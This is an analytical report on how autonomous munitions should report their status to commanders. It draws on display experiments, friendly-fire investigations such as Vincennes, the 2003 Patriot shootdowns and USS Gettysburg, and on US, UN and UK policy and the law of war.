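An ellipse can also leave out the stray. The munitions in the earlier group were 9, 8.5, 8 and 2.5 kilometres east of the launcher. Their average distance is 7 kilometres and the standard deviation is 2.6, so an outline one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 4.4 to 9.6 kilometres. The munition at 2.5 kilometres is almost 2 kilometres outside it. This is why reports from breakaway robots were important in the medium display, and a group display for weapons would need an equivalent.

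Showing every munition separately, however, can overload a commander. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites research in which performance fell once people individually controlled more than six or seven objects. Watching is easier than controlling, but a commander who also has troops to direct would struggle with twelve separate symbols. The group report suggested earlier, which outlines the group and lists exceptions separately, would suit this commander if the list also included munitions that had stopped reporting or were about to attack.

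Summaries can also save time. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), indicators that gave a high-level summary of a robot's surroundings helped people react faster when changing its level of autonomy, and reduced their workload. But a summary still has to include the fact that calls for action. A commander can read "Group degraded" quickly, but can't tell from it whether to warn the platoon.

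### When the commander sees only a summary

A local commander often depends on the operator's reading of the display as well as on the display itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator notices 90 per cent of mode changes, understands 90 per cent of those and mentions 80 per cent of the ones understood. The commander then hears a correct account of only about 65 per cent of the changes, even though no single step loses more than 20 per cent.

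The operator may also be paying attention to something other than the status display. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed the need to control the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. This design is good for finding a target, but an operator absorbed in the camera picture may not mention that the munition can be recalled for only four more minutes.

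A summary, like a recommendation, gives a conclusion. The students in the experiments could compare the software's advice with the map and figures in front of them, but a commander who hears "it's coming back" over the radio has nothing to compare it with. "Recall accepted 20 seconds ago, still searching" takes a few seconds longer to say and lets the commander reach a different conclusion. The commander may also know something the operator doesn't, such as the platoon's new route. The software in the 2016 experiment went wrong because it was missing this kind of information.

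Puscas found that several experts argue that a good interface hides a weapon's complexity rather than removing it. A local commander needs a short display, but should also be able to open the full report behind each symbol and see a list of what has changed since they last looked at the screen.

### Displays for old and uncertain reports

Experiments provide some support for predicted positions, group outlines, confidence labels and vibrating vests. None of those experiments tested an age label, fading symbols, an area of possible positions for a silent machine, or a requirement to confirm a status change, so the case for these four designs in this report rests on reasoning.

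The simplest remedy is an age label, which shows how old the displayed position is. "22 s" next to munition 4 would reveal a frozen display within moments, but the commander would still have to multiply 22 seconds by the munition's speed, 30 metres per second, to learn that it could be 660 metres from the position shown. If the label reads "22 s, up to 660 m", the commander doesn't have to calculate the distance. Like a time-out, the label should count from the time of measurement.

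If the display fades old symbols, the commander can see which parts of the map are out of date without reading any text. However, a faint symbol can suggest that the munition is leaving or becoming less dangerous, when it may be diving. It is also the easiest thing on the screen to overlook in bright sunlight. A safer version would fade the position marker but keep a solid outline and the word "armed".

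Showing an area of possible positions avoids implying that the munition is still at one exact point. The circle for munition 4 covers about 1.1 square kilometres after 20 seconds and 10 square kilometres after a minute, ignoring any error in the last reported position. With several silent munitions, the circles would soon cover the whole map, and people would probably learn to ignore them. The display could add a smaller outline around where each munition should be if it is following its orders. The commander could use the smaller outline to plan the next attack and the larger circle to decide whom to warn.

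The group ellipse in Nunnally and colleagues' experiment looks similar but shows the spread of many robots. People who have used one kind of outline may misread the other, so a display that includes both should make them look different.

If messages required confirmation, each would stay on the display until somebody responded. Puscas reports a similar suggestion for keeping supervisors alert, in which displays send operators messages asking them to check the system's status. But if twelve munitions made 48 mode changes between them in 50 minutes, somebody would have to confirm almost one a minute. After 47 routine changes, an operator is likely to confirm the 48th without reading it.

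Confirmation would work better for a few messages that require a decision, such as a refused recall or a newly selected target. The operator could type the munition's actual mode instead of pressing "OK", which would at least require reading the mode. Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody responds. Puscas notes that Patriot missile crews in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, so a confused or distracted crew could approve an attack by doing nothing. For a refused recall, an unanswered message should go to a second person after a few seconds, because the munition will keep searching while the first person is busy.

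## What has happened when commanders acted on wrong or old reports?

Commanders in real engagements have had far less time than the students in the display experiments, and nobody told them after each decision whether they had been right. Investigators have reconstructed a few of these decisions in detail. Most involved crewed ships and missile batteries, and the wrong information was usually about a target, not the weapon itself. But it reached the commander through sensors, software, a display and other people, much as a report from an autonomous weapon would.

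### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded radar data and many of the buttons the operators pressed. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the recordings with the crew's testimony.

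The Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, which airlines shared with the Iranian air force. It climbed steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain, Will Rogers, was directing the fight.

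| Time (GMT) | Recorded distance and altitude | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | Detected the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching |
| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles, 10,000 feet | Warned the aircraft again but held fire |
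| 06:53:45 | 15 nautical miles, over 11,000 feet | Began to tell the captain that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 nautical miles, over 12,000 feet | Turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 feet | Hit it with the first missile |

The military code was probably genuine, but it came from a different aircraft. To read a code, the operator placed a small range window over an aircraft on the screen. The window did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the operator apparently left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus had gone. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the receiver could pick up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Someone then added the label "F-14" to the ship's large screens. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the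 warning.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer called them out repeatedly, eventually shouting, although the console at that position would have shown a climb. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the same figures on his own console but passed on the spoken reports without checking them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screen Rogers was watching could not display altitude. A neighbouring screen drew the 20-nautical-mile-wide airway as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre.

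Fogarty's team suggested that the petty officer had read out distances that others took for altitudes, or had mixed up the two numbers. Navy medical specialists added that, under stress, people who already believed they were watching an F-14 could have interpreted what they saw to fit that belief. Several of the ship's crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The Airbus fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The ship's written report that afternoon still described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet.

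The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was in much the same position as a local commander who hears about a munition from its operator. He was aboard a ship in Bahrain whose data link was not working, so he had only the voice radio. The crew of the Vincennes told him that an F-14 was approaching. He had no way to check the identification, and he agreed to an engagement if the crew warned the aircraft first. If they had reported that the aircraft had sent one brief military code, a civilian code since then, and no radar signals, the report would have taken a few seconds longer and might have prompted a question.

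David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, a less capable ship than Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office, Carlson correctly judged it to be an airliner because it was climbing gradually and emitting no fighter radar. He assumed that Vincennes had better information and kept his assessment to himself. His decision was also easier, since the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

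The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He also noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

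The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported Crowe's other argument, that Rogers already had permission to fire when he was told the aircraft was descending. But Rogers had said he would engage at 20 miles and then let the aircraft come closer, so permission alone had not been enough to make him fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

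### Did a reused track number mislead the captain?

Rogers later offered another explanation for the reports of a descent. Ships in the task force shared their radar tracks over Link 11, an older network than Link 16, and gave each aircraft a four-digit number. Vincennes first numbered the Airbus 4474. Within about a minute Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the network and sent 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

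*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, includes the account Rogers gave Dotterway. Rogers said he asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The console then displayed the American jet, descending at about 450 knots. Nothing had alerted either man that the Airbus now had a different number.

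Cox presents this version as fact, but Fogarty concludes in his report that no "track crossover" took place, on the grounds that no two aircraft were using 4131 at the same time. That doesn't address Rogers's complaint that two aircraft used 4474 one after the other.

The recordings partly support him. During the minute that began at 06:52, an operator called up the second 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots and an altitude of 11,900 feet. Another crew member remembered the descent starting when the Airbus was between 25 and 20 miles away, which was at about that moment. But the second 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later. Fogarty's team found that the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 06:53:45, when there was probably no 4474 left to look up. Investigators couldn't recover what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their own consoles,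 so the recordings cannot settle the question.

Dotterway found an almost perfect relationship between the aircraft's distance and its altitude (a correlation of –0.997), which fell to –0.293 when she included the reading for the second 4474. The drop confirms that the reading belonged to another aircraft, but not that anybody passed it to Rogers. She later returned to the subject with her thesis adviser in *The Vicennes incident*, which treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

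If Rogers is right, an age label on the aircraft's position would not have revealed his mistake. The position on the screen was current, but the number he remembered was about four minutes out of date. The same mistake could send a recall to the wrong munition. An autonomous weapon should therefore keep the same number for its whole flight. If a network has to renumber it, the display should show the old number beside the new one for several minutes. Networks should also wait before reusing a released number.

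### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied all three incidents and published a short summary, but its full report is classified.

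The Board found that Mode IV, the coded radio exchange by which friendly aircraft identified themselves, had "performed very poorly". The same failure had already shown up in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it.

Radar aircraft and Navy ships were watching the same sky and might have corrected the mistake. But the Board found that the communication links, the means of matching one sensor's tracks with another's, and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak, so a crew that saw an incoming missile on its screen might have had nobody to ask.

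Finally, the Board criticized how crews operated the system. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to consider each target. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

An error that is very rare per sortie can still make up a large share of a weapon's attacks. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is one loss per 20,500, but counted with the nine missiles, those two aircraft are 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report on human performance gives the same share. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre requested that report because he found the rate unacceptable.

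The Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. If every battery had seen every sortie once, two fatal errors would be a rate of less than one per million sightings. To be 95 per cent confident that errors are rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million sightings without an error. No test range can provide that many, so a commander can't assume that a clean test record will hold once friendly aircraft outnumber real targets by thousands to one.

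Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft because Iraq's air force was not flying. A rule against firing at aircraft would have been sensible, but it would have helped only if the crew knew the target was an aircraft, not when the software displayed it as a missile.

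The earlier warning about inadequately trained crews comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other Army air-defence systems. His warning fits the Board's finding that the Army had taught operators to trust the software.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also expected missiles and aircraft to arrive at the same time in later wars. That makes its main recommendation, more operator control, hard to carry out, because the more missiles are arriving, the less time a crew has to check each one. Safe corridors avoid this problem by reducing the number of friendly aircraft that a battery has to classify.

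### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that belonged to the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The Navy released the findings of its investigation on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

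Gettysburg's captain believed the friendly jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. He had some reason to expect an attack. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a chart in the investigation showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces since October 2023. Gettysburg had arrived in the area only four days before the shooting.

Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly: their coded replies to the ship's identification equipment, and the positions shared over Link 16. Air Force Times reports that both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had become worse, with regular outages, and the strike group had done almost nothing about a series of identification faults.

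According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the people on watch also did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. News of the failed functions had not moved up the chain of command in a form that gave decision-makers an accurate picture. Shortly before the engagement, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

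A hypothetical calculation shows why a crew needs to know the condition of its equipment. Suppose nine in ten aircraft or missiles approaching a ship are friendly, and hostile ones never send a friendly reply. If the equipment gets a reply from 98 per cent of the friendly ones, a contact that does not reply is hostile 85 per cent of the time. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 40 per cent, that figure falls to 16 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know about the fault will treat a missing reply as much stronger evidence than it is. The display therefore has to show "equipment degraded" together with "no reply".

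The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. An account on the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online adds that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited his options. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him understand it again.

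In a short summary reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, meaning that people did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. The summary leaves out the faulty equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic, which fits the fuller accounts better. The Navy's explanation is compatible with equipment faults, because a better-trained crew might have noticed them and asked what they meant.

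### Drone boats off California, 2025

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) reports that BlackSea Technologies made the moving boat and its competitor Saronic made the stalled one. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

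A more dangerous accident had happened a few weeks earlier, on 23 June. A support boat was towing a BlackSea craft out of a harbour when the craft moved unexpectedly and capsized the boat, leaving its captain in the water. DefenseScoop reports that the Navy asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for urgent help rescuing him and ended the test early.

Nobody has published what the operators' screens showed in either accident. In July the officials evidently knew that the first boat had stopped, because they were trying to restart it. It is unclear whether that information reached the second boat or the person supervising it. The stalled boat could have reported its position and fault correctly to its own controllers while the other company's system received nothing.

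GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a brief retelling of the news reports, attributes both accidents to software faults and human error, including breaks in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. If that is right, one of the lost connections may have been inside a boat. Autonomy software that has lost its connection to the engine controls can't report what the engine is doing, even if the radio works.

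The captain of the support boat mainly needed to know whether the engine of the craft behind him could start. Reports to anyone who works close to the machine should include this. For towing, a switch that physically disconnects the engine would be safer than any report, because it works even when the software is wrong.

### Which failures were about age, gaps or false data?

| Case | Old information | Missing information | False information | Causes beyond reporting |
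|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A range window left over the airfield, perhaps an outdated track number | Altitude and airway width on the large screens, Sides's assessment | Military code, descent | A gunboat battle, minutes to decide, no answer to warnings |
| Patriot | Not established | Tracks and advice from other units | Aircraft classified as missiles | Training to trust largely automatic operation |
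| Gettysburg | Possible during Link 16 outages | Which identification functions worked | Jets taken for missiles | Little joint training, weak challenge to the captain |
| Drone boats | Not established | Perhaps the first boat's stop, the towed craft's engine state | Not established | Fast boats close together, towing with an engine that could start |

Old information was not clearly the main cause of any of the shootings. On Vincennes, the radar data was correct and only seconds old, and the errors arose between the console and the captain. Faster reporting would have given him the same false altitude sooner. On Gettysburg, a plain statement of which equipment had failed would have helped most. A Patriot crew needed to check its software's classification against data from a sensor that was not subject to the same error.

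Several of the false values on Vincennes were correct for a different aircraft or a different time. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, and 7,800 feet was the Airbus's altitude after the missile had hit it. If Rogers is right, the descent was that of an American jet. A range check would not have caught any of these errors. To catch them, software has to store each value with its source and time, and display both on request.

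It is unclear how much a perfect report would have changed. Fogarty's team lists 16 grounds for Rogers's decision and finds that two pieces of information behind them, the military code and the descent, contradicted the ship's own data. Many of the other grounds were true but fitted an airliner as well as a fighter. For example, the aircraft had left a shared airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer.

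The pilot was busy talking to air traffic controllers and may have stayed silent because he never heard the distress channel. The ship could not easily call him on the controllers' frequencies, because it had only one radio for the civilian band and changing that radio's preset channels could take more than an hour.

Some critics think the mistake came before any of these reports. Cox writes that other captains in the area believed Rogers had created the situation through his own aggressiveness. Vincennes had left its assigned station and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, and Less did not know this when he approved the gunfire. If he had received a status report on the ship's position, he might have ordered Vincennes to turn back before the Airbus took off.

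The investigators judged the two cruiser captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, even though it was wrong, while the Gettysburg inquiry judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. The second standard is harder on a commander and gives him a stronger reason to find out what his equipment's reports leave out, but it is fair only if someone has made that information easy to find.

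### What the public record leaves out

Four cases are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens. Three of them involve air defence, where a crew may have minutes or seconds to decide. A commander who has to recall a circling munition may have more time but can see less. In all the shootings, people made or approved the decision to fire. With an autonomous weapon, a false classification could lead directly to an attack, and the commander might hear of it only afterwards.

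The evidence is also uneven. Systems aboard the Vincennes recorded events second by second, and the recordings contradict what several honest witnesses remembered. The Navy initially withheld some details of its Vincennes report, including the ship's entry into Iranian waters. The public has only a few pages of summary on Patriot. The evidence on the drone boats comes from videos and unnamed sources, and it covers what happened on the water but not at the controls.

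No 2026 case involving a newer autonomous weapon is comparably documented yet. The Ukrainian drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states come closest, but what their operators saw is still unknown. The 2010 Fire Scout incident is better documented than most newer incidents.

Near misses usually become public only by accident. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea misidentified an American MQ-9 drone and fired at it. Ubiratã Online reports that the missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Fogarty's inquiry uncovered another near miss. On 8 June 1988 the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight turned as the ship directed, which brought it dangerously close to another airliner.

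Correct decisions are documented even less. In the month before the Vincennes shooting, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. Nobody recorded how many of the ships' crews first misidentified an aircraft and then corrected the mistake from a display, or how many relied on a false report without causing harm.

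## What do policy, the law of war and testing require?

The main public rules on autonomous weapons call for human judgement, care and some feedback from the weapon. They mostly let designers and armies decide which values the weapon reports, how old those values may be, and whether they reach the local commander.

### The US directive

The Department of Defense comes closest to a rule on status reports in its 2023 directive, which requires the interface between people and an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to "provide transparent feedback on system status". The interface must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and be easy for them to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform.

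The stated purpose of this rule is to help operators make good decisions about engaging targets, but a local commander has other decisions to make, such as whether to warn a platoon. An operator's screen could fully satisfy the rule even if the gateway removed the mode and permission state before the report reached the commander's map. Elsewhere, the directive requires that weapons allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the armed services train them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do. That training does not tell a commander what munition 4 is doing at 14:38.

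The directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. An operator can't give that input while the data link is down, so a weapon that reaches its limits during that time must end the engagement.

A weapon that loses its link does not have to stop if it is still within its limits. Munition 4 could lose its link at 14:20, attack an armoured vehicle in Area B at 14:40 and comply with this rule throughout, provided that Area B and 14:45 were the limits the commander wanted. The department also states that keeping the risk of failure acceptably low does not mean never attacking, so a poor link alone need not prevent a launch.

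The Department of Defense published the first version of the directive in 2012. Several of the differences affect reporting:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets | No separate rule |
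| New operating states | Testers must test each one | Testers must test each one as the Pentagon's test office directs |
| Mines | Excluded | Excluded |

Neither version of the directive defines "traceable" or "transparent" feedback. In ordinary use, transparent feedback is feedback an operator can understand at the time, and traceable feedback is feedback investigators can later follow to its source. Both would have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The change to "transparent" may not be meant to change anything, since Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive was the same. The 2023 text also separately requires that relevant personnel be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources.

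The missing rule on lost links matters less because the 2023 text treats a weapon as autonomous if it has any mode in which it is meant to select its own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt group, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases. A company can still build a munition that selects its own targets after losing its link, but it must get approval for that behaviour first.

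Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that it gives transparent feedback on its status. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases. The design rule still applies after a waiver, but the weapon can be fielded without a senior official checking that the designers followed it.

The directive does not apply to mines or unexploded ordnance. It therefore covers Munition 4 while the munition is circling, but arguably not once it has come down in a field with its warhead intact. Troops on foot may need to know its condition even more at that point. Other rules partly fill this gap. A separate UN protocol, for example, requires armies to record where they lay mines. The boundary is less clear for networked munitions such as Spider, which the US Army developed as an alternative to conventional landmines. Spider's operator controls grenade launchers on the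 ground by radio, and the troops who have to cross that ground depend on the launchers' reported state.

### The revision that was due in September

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, allowed 90 days, until 3 September, for a new version of the directive. Just Security described the revision as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so there may be new instructions that are not public. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to what US weapons must report.

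The memorandum requires AI used for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. This goes further than the directive's rule because it includes outcomes and is not tied to the operator's interface. A commander who wants to know whether a strike destroyed its target, and not just whether the munition dived, could cite the word "outcomes". But the memorandum sets no rule for status reports, and its definition does not specify who does the monitoring or how recent the information has to be.

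Some members of Congress worry that the revision will weaken the rules. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary how he would manage the risks if a new version compressed testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first. He added that Congress had a chance to write a requirement for human judgement into law.

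Even the present rules cause confusion. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the department used autonomous capabilities. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already called the requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The directive's text supports him, because it requires human judgement but not a person's approval of each attack. A commander who believed the official might expect munition 4 to send a request for approval, which it will never do.

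CSIS proposes a broader change, in which the definition of an autonomous weapon would include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the warhead. The proposal doesn't address status reports, but it could improve them. Under that definition, the rule on transparent feedback would apply to the command software too, and a gateway that dropped the permission state would be harder to justify.

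### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons whatever a country's own policy requires. The most relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Its second paragraph requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one", if the target is specially protected, as hospitals are, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty part of customary law, which binds every state.

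Suppose munition 4 goes silent at 14:20 and a scout radios the commander at 14:25 that families on tractors are driving into Area B. The danger is now apparent, although the munition reported nothing. The commander must do what is feasible, such as sending a recall on every available channel, stopping any renewals of the permission to attack, and warning the families. Carrying out this duty depends more on sending signals to the munition than on receiving them from it. A munition that can receive but not transmit could still carry out the recall, though the commander wouldn't know it had.

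In other cases only the weapon has the information. If its software mistakes a tractor for a tank and targets it, people may be unaware that it has chosen any target. The commander could discover the mistake in time only if the weapon reported the target, preferably with a picture, early enough for an order to reach it before impact.

Lawyers can read the duty to cancel an attack in at least two ways when no reports arrive. The narrow reading takes "becomes apparent" to refer to what somebody actually knows, so a commander who has heard nothing has no reason to cancel. Armies have always fired shells that nobody can call back. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. A commander whose link to the weapon is dead still has the authority but may have no practical way to cancel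 the attack.

The broader reading relies on the rest of Article 57. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the targets and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. On this view, a commander cannot escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that never reports. If the unit also had munitions with a working link, the commander made the mistake of launching one without it.

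The broader reading is more convincing for weapons that stay in the air long. A shell lands within a minute or two, leaving little time for conditions on the ground to change, whereas a Harpy NG can search for nine hours. But the law requires only what is feasible, and a Ukrainian unit under constant jamming may have no munition that can report reliably. The unit's commander can still be expected to set a smaller area and an earlier expiry time.

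The two sides may also disagree about what the "attack" is. If it is the whole 50-minute flight, the commander's duty to suspend it runs from launch to landing. If each dive is a separate attack, a new duty begins whenever the software selects a target, and in a silent munition only the software can detect a problem. Software can be designed to abort when it detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, but the legal duty still belongs to people, so the commander would have to know before launch how well the software does this.

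### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

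*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back from a binding protocol by 2028 to a "framework protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

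Supporters of a treaty were disappointed, including the ICRC, which repeated its call for binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the experts now have a mandate to draft something, but any party can still block a binding version in 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes all 98 as supporters, while JURIST more cautiously describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

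The working draft by the experts' group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (CCW GGE on LAWS) matters more for status reports than the mandate does. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes the condition that states may use such weapons only in line with the law of war, including precautions in attack, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Later versions may differ, and in September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold describes as heavily watered down.

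An earlier draft came closer to requiring reports. It called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The experts removed this wording, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked them to restore it. "Those responsible" would have included the local commander as well as the operator. Explaining a weapon's effects to the commander would require a record of what it did and why, but not necessarily a live report.

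Other passages concern what people must understand about a weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a paragraph on measures that would help users understand how a system functions. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) reports that the same part of the draft refers to a "chain of human command and control", a phrase that would at least include people above the operator. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair replaced "user" with "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The change doesn't decide who receives reports, but "user" more obviously covers a local commander than "operator" does.

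In September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still praised the draft for combining prohibitions with regulations. The November mandate no longer mentions either, so the experts could keep or abandon that structure.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence sets its policy in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The standard in the 13 November 2024 version is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education website. The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

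The British term "oversight" fits status reports better than the American term "judgment" because it suggests that somebody is watching, while a commander can exercise judgment just once, before launch. But both standards use the word "appropriate", which can be interpreted broadly. A British and an American officer could use the same munition with the same ten-minute reporting interval, and each could claim to meet their own country's standard.

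### Supervision or limits set in advance

Behind these phrases are two different ideas of how a commander stays in charge. One is continuous supervision, in which a person follows the weapon throughout its flight and can stop it. The other, sometimes called "meaningful human command", treats the decision to launch as the main act of control. The commander sets the area, time, targets and conditions for aborting, and the weapon works within them, as Petraeus and Flanagan describe in Ukraine. The two ask for different reports:

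| | Continuous supervision | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A working link, display and abort command | The limits and software version actually loaded on board |
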